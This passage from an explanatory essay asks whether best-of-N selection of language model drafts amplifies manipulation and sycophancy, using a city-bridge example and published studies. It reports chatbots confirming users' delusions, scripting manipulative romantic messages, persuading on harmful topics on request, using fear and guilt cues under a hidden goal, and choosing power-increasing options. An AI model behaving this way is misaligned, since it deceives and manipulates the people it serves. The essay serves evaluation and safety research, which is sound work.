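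Paul Christiano, whose work helped prompt the post, said it wasn't clear why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong answered that a powerful search needs only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation would mean having essentially solved how to get human values right. With best-of-N, a developer who replaces the official with a preference model can raise N from sixteen to ten thousand without improving the judgement.

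Armstrong later softened his position when a reader asked whether careful modelling of our uncertainty and preferences could deal with such problems, so that only naive optimisation would be disastrous. He largely agreed, but thought "some anti-optimising pressure might still be useful" against any remaining effects.

### From possible worlds to human-like text

One sceptical reader objected that nobody can look into whole universes, so he couldn't see how a siren could seduce him if it couldn't sing to him. Text from a language model does reach its reader. But the set of texts being searched is very different from the set of all possible worlds.

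Sixteen draws from a frozen model are less likely to contain extreme text than an exhaustive search, which would include whatever text best exploits the official, however bizarre. The model has learned mainly from human writing, so the draws will seldom go far beyond what some person might have written. There is also less room to hide anything, since the official can read every word of a two-page plan. But she can't inspect the bridge as it will be in ten years, so Armstrong's worry about simple criteria still applies to a plan's predictions.

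Filtering makes ordinary rhetoric more common. A commenter noticed that giving likelier worlds more weight in Armstrong's search also brings in human preferences, because people act to bring about the worlds they like. Human-like text similarly brings in human purposes, including getting people to sign things. Armstrong's small search was safe only if no part of the options was optimising for approval, and human writing doesn't meet that condition. Advertisers, campaigners and fraudsters chose their words to win people over, and often kept the ones that worked. A model that has learned from their writing can reproduce their techniques in a draft about a bridge without any motive to do so.

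### Where the two cases part

Both sides can accept the N-fold limit and that selection can favour deceptive text without any intent to deceive. They disagree about four factual questions.

1. What does approval favour? Defenders expect people to prefer accurate and useful answers on the whole, in which case filtering would often remove manipulation. Critics expect flattery and unearned confidence to win often enough to matter.
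2. How rare are manipulative outputs before filtering? Sixteen drafts are nearly harmless if the base rate is one in a million, but not if it is one in twenty.
3. How does the effect grow with the number of candidates? Defenders point to diminishing returns, while critics fear that a bias too slight to notice among sixteen drafts could decide the outcome among thousands.
4. What happens when selection is repeated? Defenders stress that a frozen model returns to the same base distribution for each new prompt. Critics reply that a conversation may involve dozens of selections, and that the winning text can find its way into later prompts or into the training of the next model.

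## Whether human approval favours manipulative answers

Filtering raises the rate of manipulation, as its critics fear, only if manipulative answers tend to win more approval, so this question comes before the other three. In the earlier case, one draft in five flatters the official. If flattery makes no difference to her scores, one in five of the plans she approves will be flattering, whether she chooses from sixteen drafts or sixteen thousand. If a compliment lowers a draft's score by 0.3 standard deviations, the share falls to about 13% with sixteen drafts, and more drafts would lower it further.

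Average approval of manipulative answers doesn't fully determine whether filtering makes them more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-N makes a behaviour more common when it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. With N candidates, a draft that beats a share u of fresh drafts becomes about N × u^(N−1) times as likely to be the output, so a property spreads if drafts that have it average a higher u^(N−1) than the rest. With two candidates, that average is the average rank. With sixteen, it is the average of the rank's fifteenth power, so drafts below the top hardly count.

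Manipulative answers that divide opinion could lose most comparisons with honest ones and still become more common when a filter chooses from more drafts. Suppose 20% of drafts are manipulative, and scores are normally distributed in both groups. The manipulative drafts score 0.3 standard deviations lower on average than the honest ones, but their scores have a standard deviation 50% larger. Picking the higher-scoring of two drafts lowers the manipulative share to 18%, while picking the highest-scoring of sixteen raises it to 29%. Most evidence on what people approve of comes from comparisons of two answers, which could miss this effect.

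### What chatbot users approve of

In the largest study of approval in ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", a broader category than manipulation. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs. It has value judgement distortion potential if the user hands moral judgements over to the AI, and action distortion potential if the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, such as what to write to an estranged brother.

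A small language model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild reality distortion potential, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot as severe. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

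Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds appeared in more than one in 10,000.

To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential. This supports the critics, since a selector that shared these users' tastes would tend to favour the flagged conversations.

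The approval rate for flagged conversations can't be much higher than average, because the average is already close to 80%. Even if users had approved of every flagged conversation, it would have been only about a quarter higher. A filter that blocked every answer that would get a thumbs-down could therefore raise the share of flagged conversations by a factor of at most about 1.25. A selector with a finer scale than thumbs-up or thumbs-down might do more, since it could also prefer some approved answers to others.

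The ratings also can't be read directly as preferences, because each one applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer to the same message. Someone who comes for reassurance and gets it may be easier to please than someone whose code still doesn't run. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but people who want reassurance could still be easier to please within any one subject.

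Reality distortion comes closest to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it. Its most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, while outright fabrication was rare. In some of the worst conversations, users described being stalked by coordinated groups, and the model answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. Such answers misrepresent information in a way likely to damage the user's decisions. Action distortion is a more doubtful case, because a complete script for a difficult phone call may be the help the user needed. Users' approval of such scripts is therefore weak evidence about whether they approve of being manipulated.

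The researchers searched the conversations for signs that users had actually adopted a false belief, or had acted or judged against their own values. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements were rated well below the baseline. This is partly because the signs included expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". But the result also fits the obvious explanation that people approve of an answer when they receive it and disapprove after seeing its consequences. Best-of-N uses only the initial approval.

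Waiting wouldn't always help, though. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false still scored above the baseline. In the December sample, most of these users kept expressing the belief, even though some had ended relationships or lost money over it. Under the test of reflection, this is dangerous persuasion if they would reject the belief after seeing the evidence clearly, but they hadn't rejected it, and their approval stayed high.

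### Preference models as selectors

A preference model might inherit the users' leaning or correct it, and Sharma and colleagues tested this with best-of-N. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported the distortion. For example, if the user asked for a moral verdict, giving one directly counted as support, while asking about the user's own values did not. The researchers then used a preference model to choose among growing numbers of replies. This model was about the same size as Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

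Selection with this preference model did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so the amplification factor was close to 1. That is much better than the critics feared, and it suggests that a preference model can avoid the stronger leaning towards such replies in raw user ratings. However, it does not support the hope that a well-trained selector will remove them. An average near 1 can also hide opposite effects on different prompts, and on some prompts the model scored the disempowering reply higher.

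One of those prompts shows why the result is difficult to interpret. A user with a report due, laundry to do and no lunch asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply ordered the user to stop and eat immediately. The other gave much the same advice and then asked what sounded more doable. The preference model scored them 0.84 and −0.14, which corresponds to a 73% chance of people preferring the first, if the scores follow the usual formula. Yet the first reply seems harmless to a hungry person. The researchers admit that their grader was noisy and sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently because of a phrase like "but you know best". The test therefore measures bossiness as well as any more harmful manipulation, and a selector could favour one of these traits while showing no preference for the combination.

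An earlier study, also led by Mrinank Sharma, found that filtering could reduce sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, drew up to 32 candidates from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and let the preference model behind Claude 2 choose. These systems are now several generations old, so the experiment matters for its design more than its numbers. Two of its measures were

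- answer sycophancy, which is how far the accuracy of an answer shifts when the user hints at a belief about it, and
- mimicry sycophancy, which is how often the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, though it knows the right poet.

Both fell as the number of candidates rose. They fell further when the same preference model was given a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The model and the candidates were unchanged, so the added exchange accounted for the entire difference. The preference model could evidently distinguish some of the more truthful answers but didn't give truth enough weight by default.

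When Anthropic trained Claude 2 against the same preference model, mimicry sycophancy rose instead. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the training began from a different model and used different prompts. Still, the difference suggests that a trained model's behaviour isn't a reliable guide to what a filter does, even if both use the same scores.

In the most severe test, the researchers deliberately skewed the base distribution towards sycophancy by prompting the model to agree convincingly with each of 266 common misconceptions. The model generated 4,096 replies per misconception, and the Claude 2 preference model selected one. Selection still reduced sycophancy on average. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always chose a truthful reply when there was one.

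These two figures reflect different kinds of failure. For about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, none of the 4,096 replies corrected the user, so no selector could have delivered a correction. Rare honest replies are hard to surface for the same reason as rare manipulative ones. For roughly another half, a truthful reply was available, but the preference model scored another reply higher. This is less surprising given that the researchers had defined the hardest misconceptions as those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. A selector that rates an error as fairly likely to be true can't be expected to filter it out, and more candidates may not help, since they also include more convincing versions of the error.

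### What the preference data reward

Preference models learn from pairs of answers, so a bias towards flattery might come from those pairs. The 2023 study examined 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled the answers on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. However, no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

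Other researchers often cited such results when they blamed human feedback for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, narrow that claim considerably. Their main point is that agreeing with somebody is often right. If the official says that the old bridge is too narrow for two lorries, and it is, a plan that agrees with her isn't flattery. They therefore had a language model grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They graded answers from HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people comparing chatbots on an open website, and Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

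| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In all three datasets, the most common outcome was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and less than 53% in the third.

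If agreeable answers scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher, we would expect a figure of about 59%. The same advantage raised flattering plans from 20% to 29% of the official's approvals, so a preference that looks weak in pairwise comparisons is not negligible when choosing from sixteen. But this calculation treats all agreement as flattery, and much of the preference in these data was for agreeing with true claims. For the factual claims in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, for instance, the gap was larger when the claim was valid than when experts disagreed about it.

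The exception in the table is Chatbot Arena on invalid moral claims, which include unfair judgements about other people. Voters' preference for agreeable answers was strongest there, and it grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the contrast is partly due to how each dataset collects judgements. Chatbot Arena voters choose what they personally like, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers imagined themselves as the user, and Community Alignment may have prompted people to think about values.

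That matters here because the Chatbot Arena voter most resembles the official, who reads the drafts and may be flattered by them. The comparison needs a little care, since the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also be better in other ways. Sixteen drafts from one frozen model would differ less. Even so, this is the critics' best evidence in the preference data. People judging answers for themselves seem fairly ready to reward agreement where they most need correcting, and users who signalled that they weren't open to disagreement preferred agreement more strongly.

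The evidence from personal advice is less worrying. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies answers that protect the user's self-image when there is no fact to check. In 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets, preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions without question, or to suggest coping with a problem instead of changing it. So approval favoured a gentle manner but didn't clearly favour the wrong substance, and an answer can comfort the user while still telling them a hard truth. The preference for indirect language also goes against some critics' fear that people will reward unearned confidence, although people may want a different tone for personal advice than for technical questions. A later version of the study used four datasets, and Bhattacharjee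 and colleagues describe the differences it found as small.

A finished chatbot's sycophancy is poor evidence about what human approval favours, because the chatbot may have learned most of it before being trained on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through their training, using three tests of sycophancy. After learning to imitate written examples of good answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. A chatbot's sycophancy does still affect how many flattering drafts a filter has to choose from.

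A selector can also favour flattery without human votes. Developers sometimes have a language model score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write such criteria for twenty values they expected to cause trouble, including empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model against each set of criteria, and against a matching set that favoured the opposite value. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the original sets and 36.9% with the opposing ones. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment involved training, but a filter that used the social harmony criteria would presumably have a similar effect, because it would give the same sort of answer its highest scores.

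### When the approver is not the reader

When the official approves a leaflet about the bridge toll, her approval reflects only her own scruples and her prediction of how the residents will respond. Compliments to the residents don't flatter her, so flattery biases her approval less than it would if the leaflet were written for her.

A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues offers a little evidence on how people judge replies written for someone else. Crowdworkers compared two replies to a person who held a misconception. One corrected the person and explained why, and the other agreed convincingly. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, without internet access to check the facts. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The misconceptions weren't their own, so their mistakes suggest that a well-written falsehood can win approval without flattering the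 person judging it.

The official may also predict the residents' reaction poorly. Suppose she picks the more persuasive of two leaflets only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

This would weaken filtering considerably. If both her judgements and the effects are normally distributed, a success rate of 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. The leaflet that seems most persuasive out of sixteen would then be about 0.44 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical one, compared with 1.77 if the choice were based on actual effect. The city would do better to write two leaflets, test both on residents and keep the more persuasive one, which would give a gain of 0.56.

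An official who forecasts this badly is unlikely to find text that is unusually persuasive to third parties by filtering. This protects them from both honest and manipulative persuasion, because she can't reliably tell which leaflets of either kind will work. The protection would weaken if a developer replaced her judgement with a model trained on measured changes in belief. Poor forecasting also doesn't stop her from choosing manipulative leaflets. If she believes that frightening people works, she can recognise a frightening leaflet and choose it every time, so the share of manipulative leaflets could rise a lot while their average effect rises only slightly.

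Her scruples might prevent that, but not everyone has them. In some of the Claude conversations, users asked for romantic messages to send to another person, over fifty or a hundred exchanges. The model supplied exact wording, emojis, instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying, and tactics that Sharma and colleagues describe as psychological manipulation. The users mostly accepted the messages as written. Sharma and colleagues chose these conversations as examples of a problem, so they don't show how common such users are. Other users who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners and relatives wrote back that they regretted it, sometimes after the other person had rejected or blocked them. They had also approved the messages before sending them, but misjudged how they would be received.

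## How often an unfiltered model produces manipulative text

The amount of manipulation a filter can deliver depends on p, the base rate of manipulative drafts. This rate varies with the prompt, the model and its settings, the definition of manipulation, and whether one counts replies or whole conversations. Published figures range from under one in a thousand to about nine in ten, largely because researchers have counted different things.

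How often an unfiltered model produces manipulative text probably depends most on the prompt. The official might ask the planner model for a leaflet that frightens residents into accepting the toll, ask for a persuasive leaflet without saying how it should persuade, or ask for a bus depot plan and receive one that flatters her. In the first case, if the model complies, she hardly needs a filter, because the first draft will do. The dispute about filtering is over manipulation that nobody requested, which is also the hardest kind to measure.

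### Persuasion on request

The Attempt to Persuade Eval tests whether models will argue for harmful things when asked. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed each model to persuade a user that a statement was right. They used 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and acts that practically everyone condemns, such as human trafficking. GPT-4o played the user, with an initial belief in the statement of at most 20 out of 100.

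GPT-4o also judged whether each message tried to persuade the user, regardless of whether it was likely to succeed. A separate model identified refusals. When three researchers labelled a sample by hand, the judge agreed with their majority view 84% of the time, and 77% of the time on the harmful topics. The researchers also told models how hard to persuade and had the judge guess the intensity from the text. On GPT-4o's messages, the judge's accuracy fell from 86% with two levels of intensity to 2% with a hundred, so the evaluation only records whether a message tried to persuade.

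An attempt to persuade isn't necessarily manipulative. Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements, and even an honest argument that the Earth orbits the Sun counts as an attempt. The harmful topics are more informative, since there is hardly an honest case for trafficking people. GPT-4o attempted persuasion in its first reply on 59 of the 100 harmful topics, although it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on around 30% of them, while some other models, including OpenAI's o3, almost always refused.

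*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro made attempts on about 90% of them at its low reasoning setting, which limits how much the model reasons before answering, but on only about 25% at its high setting. When two sentences were removed from the prompt, including one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, the rate was 75%. The same model therefore had very different base rates for nearly the same request.

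The value of p can also change while a model's name stays the same. Kowal and colleagues tested three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to June 2025. After they reported their results to Google, the rate of attempts on some harmful topics fell by about 50 percentage points. Each release may have been frozen, but a developer who measured p in May and was still using the model under the same product name in July would have had the wrong value.

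At rates like these, a filter adds little, because anyone who wants manipulative text can get it within a few tries. The evaluation doesn't measure how often a model would include such text in a bridge plan, but it does show that several models could write it readily. If they rarely do so unasked, that is probably because nothing in the prompt calls for it or because training has discouraged it, rather than because they are unable to.

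### A goal without an instruction to manipulate

The toll leaflet is an in-between case, since the official wants to win the residents over but hasn't asked for tricks. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied something similar by giving Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting a participant to support a policy. In one version, they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation, but otherwise let it choose its method.

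A second language model then checked the replies about public policy for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model writing them had instructions to use the cues, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal.

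Of these figures, 8.8% is probably the closest to the leaflet case. If it held for leaflets, at most 77% of those chosen from sixteen drafts would contain a cue, and the share would be that high only if the official always preferred such drafts. A single appeal to fear also needn't make a leaflet manipulative in the full sense. Still, a base rate of 8.8% is much too high for rarity to offer much protection.

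The rate also depends on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. Participants exchanged messages with the model for at least five rounds. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower, but the rate per conversation could still easily be two or three times the rate per reply.

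The list of cues doesn't include flattery. If all sixteen drafts for an official praised her judgement but contained none of the listed cues, the measured base rate would be zero. A broader definition that included flattery could give a rate of 100%.

Rates measured on simulated users may also be too high. Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic dialogues too, and the model used more manipulative cues in those than with real participants. The Attempt to Persuade Eval uses only simulated users, so its rates might be inflated as well.

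### Whether the cues work

How often a model produces manipulative cues can differ from how often it succeeds in manipulating people. Akbulut and colleagues measured success separately, by comparing people who had talked to the model with people who had read one-sided information cards. They asked participants for their views before and after, then gave them a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

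On public policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards on several measures. The version told to manipulate did not do significantly better than the other, even though its replies contained cues more than three times as often. It did do better on one measure in finance, strengthening more people's existing beliefs, and on one in health, reversing more people's preferences between two food supplements. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is hard to say what caused those differences.

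Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

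Google said in its safety report that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but the error bars were so wide that the test could hardly have detected a real increase. They think the most likely explanation is that the model became both more inclined to manipulate and better at it. Given how little data there was, this seems to me only a plausible guess.

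If the filter screens for cues, it could therefore miss the most effective of the sixteen drafts, because that draft might contain none. A draft full of cues might also put readers off.

### Manipulation nobody asked for

DarkBench comes closer to the disputed case. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as a benchmark for manipulative design patterns, including sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged, which a model can produce without being told to persuade. It tests single replies, which suits a filter that selects one reply at a time. But its rates depend on the prompts its designers chose, so they can't be applied to whatever people ask a chatbot. Without human readers, it also can't show whether any of the replies would have worked.

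The best available figure for ordinary use comes from a study of Claude, which found that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That is less than a hundredth of the DeepMind study's 8.8%, but the two figures don't conflict. The Claude study counted only severe cases, across everything people use a chatbot for, while the DeepMind study counted any of eight cues in replies from a model with a hidden goal.

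Neither figure measures how often the official's plain request for a bridge plan produces a draft that manipulates her. Severe manipulation may well appear in fewer than one in a thousand responses to such a request, but mild flattery could be far more common. Her engineers would have to measure the rate on her own prompts, and they might find no cases.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the engineers check 10,000 single drafts and find nothing manipulative. The base rate, p, could be zero or small enough for them to have missed it. The chance of seeing no cases in n independent drafts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test. For small p, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 drafts, it is about 0.03%.

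If 10,000 test drafts contain no manipulative text, the 95% upper limit on the rate of manipulative drafts is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If the city then delivers the best of 100 drafts, and the selector prefers a manipulative draft whenever there is one, up to about 3% of deliveries could be manipulative. In general, the 95% upper limit on the share of manipulative deliveries is 1 − 0.05^(N/n), where N is the number of candidates per delivery and n is the number of clean test drafts, so the limit depends only on the ratio of N to n.

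| Clean drafts checked | Upper limit on base rate | Ceiling with 16 candidates | Ceiling with 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 38% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4.7% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 0.03% |

To keep the ceiling below 1%, the engineers need about 300 clean drafts for each candidate the filter draws. That comes to about 4,800 drafts for best-of-16, which is feasible, and about three million for best-of-10,000, which would be expensive even with an automated judge.

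The top row applies to the Attempt to Persuade Eval. A model that made no attempts to persuade on 100 harmful topics could still make them on 3% of similar requests, so a "close to zero" result on a test of that size is weak evidence about what happens when someone draws many candidates.

These are worst cases. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. Filtering with a similar model would leave a base rate of 0.03% almost unchanged.

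The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every manipulative draft. If it misses half of them, the upper limit doubles. The judge may also flag drafts that aren't manipulative. If one draft in 10,000 is manipulative and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, someone will have to read about a hundred false alarms for each real case.

The limit also applies only to the prompts and settings that the engineers tested. If they took one draft for each of 10,000 prompts, the limit applies only to the average rate across those prompts.

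### Forecasting from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating how bad the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one tested. It uses each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that one output for that prompt shows the behaviour in question. This is the base rate p for a single prompt. The method has four steps.

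1. Estimate p for each test prompt, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score against the score itself, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the point where the share is one in n, and convert that score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

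The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, in which the tails of many distributions take this form. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in a thousand. Then −ln p has halved, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is about 3%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is about 18%. On that last prompt, best-of-16 could produce the behaviour up to 96% of the time, even though the first 100 prompts gave little sign of it.

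Most of the experiments concerned instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of up to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

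Another experiment was closer to manipulation that no one had requested. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary roles, in fields such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its power. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. When the probability had not exceeded one half on any test prompt, which is when a developer would most want a forecast, the average error was 0.14.

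The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. If the official's colleagues learn from one another which phrasing gets the most enthusiastic plans, the forecast will no longer apply. The method also relies on only ten data points, which may not be extreme enough to show the shape of the tail. The researchers checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts.

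The probability of manipulation is harder to measure than that of a specific sentence. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes little compute even when the sentence is very unlikely. Flattery can take many forms, so the engineers would have to sample many drafts for each prompt and judge them all. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, by checking whole answers for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's p would exceed one half 75% of the time.

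### Probabilities too small to sample

If p is one in a billion, even a million drafts will almost certainly contain no cases. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate such small probabilities. They gave random input strings to very small models, of one to four layers, and measured how often a model's most likely next token was a particular one. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running each model on about four billion inputs. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

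Importance sampling involves searching for inputs that make the event more common, then correcting the estimate for the increased frequency of those inputs. Suppose the event occurs in 5% of the altered inputs, and the inputs that produce it are each 10,000 times as common as they were originally. The estimated probability is then 5% divided by 10,000, or five in a million.

Activation extrapolation can estimate how often an event occurs without observing a single case. It fits a distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculates how often they would produce the event. In the better version, Wu and Hilton split each set of internal numbers into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as though the two were independent, which turned 65,536 runs into more than four billion artificial ones.

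Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real application. They add that importance sampling often finds no cases of the rarest events and so returns an estimate of zero, which could be dangerously reassuring.

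Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a filter is safe would probably want that bias, since an estimate of p that is ten times too low also makes the estimated ceiling for best-of-N almost ten times too low.

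These experiments are very different from a model writing a flattering bridge plan. Their models always choose the most likely token, so all the chance variation comes from the input, whereas a filter depends on variation among drafts for the same prompt. Wu and Hilton accept that the worrying behaviours involve long passages of text, and suggest defining such an event by a second model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the output. For the official, the question could be whether a draft manipulates its reader, but the estimate would then be only as reliable as that model's answers.

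## How the effect grows with the number of candidates

Leaflets vary in how persuasive they are. One version might persuade 4% of the residents who read it, and another 6%. In such cases, the base rate is less informative than the spread, and we need to know how much more persuasive the best of N drafts is than a typical one.

### Normally distributed persuasiveness

In the simplest case, the selector always picks the most persuasive draft, and the persuasiveness of the model's drafts is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The table shows how much more persuasive the selected draft is, on average, than a typical draft, alongside a common approximation.

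| Candidates | Average lead of the best | Approximation, s√(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63s | 2.23s |
| 16 | 1.77s | 2.35s |
| 100 | 2.51s | 3.03s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 3.72s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86s | 5.26s |

The share of a normal distribution that lies more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N drafts should lie at about the point where this share is 1/N, and setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives the approximation x = √(2 ln N). The approximation is a third too high for sixteen drafts and 8% too high for a million. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a standard correction that subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln N)), which lowers the estimate for a thousand drafts to 3.12.

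The KL divergence K, which measures how far filtering moves the distribution of outputs, gives a closer figure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that no selection method can raise the average of a normally distributed quality by more than s√(2K). For sixteen candidates, K is at most 1.84, so the limit is 1.92s, and a perfect selector achieves 1.77s. Best-of-N therefore raises average persuasiveness nearly as much as any method could with the same KL divergence.

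The gain is still small for the number of drafts required. Going from sixteen drafts to a thousand less than doubles the best draft's lead over a typical one, and doubling the lead from there would take more than ten billion drafts. Suppose a typical leaflet wins over 5% of its readers, and s is one percentage point. The best of sixteen would win over 6.8%, the best of a thousand 8.2% and the best of a million 9.9%. The value of s matters more than N does. If s were three points, the best of sixteen would reach 10.3%, and if all the model's leaflets worked about equally well, a million drafts would gain the city almost nothing. Only experiments with real readers can measure s.

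### A selector who is often wrong

The city doesn't know how many residents a leaflet will win over when it chooses one, so it relies on a score from the official or from a preference model. We can treat the score as real persuasiveness plus an error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the formula for this case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If persuasiveness has variance s² and the error is independent and normal with variance e², then on average a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of a high score's lead over the average score is real. That fraction is r², where r is the correlation between score and persuasiveness. The winner's score leads the average score by the number in the table times √(s² + e²). Multiplying by r² gives the real lead, which is r times the number in the table, in units of s.

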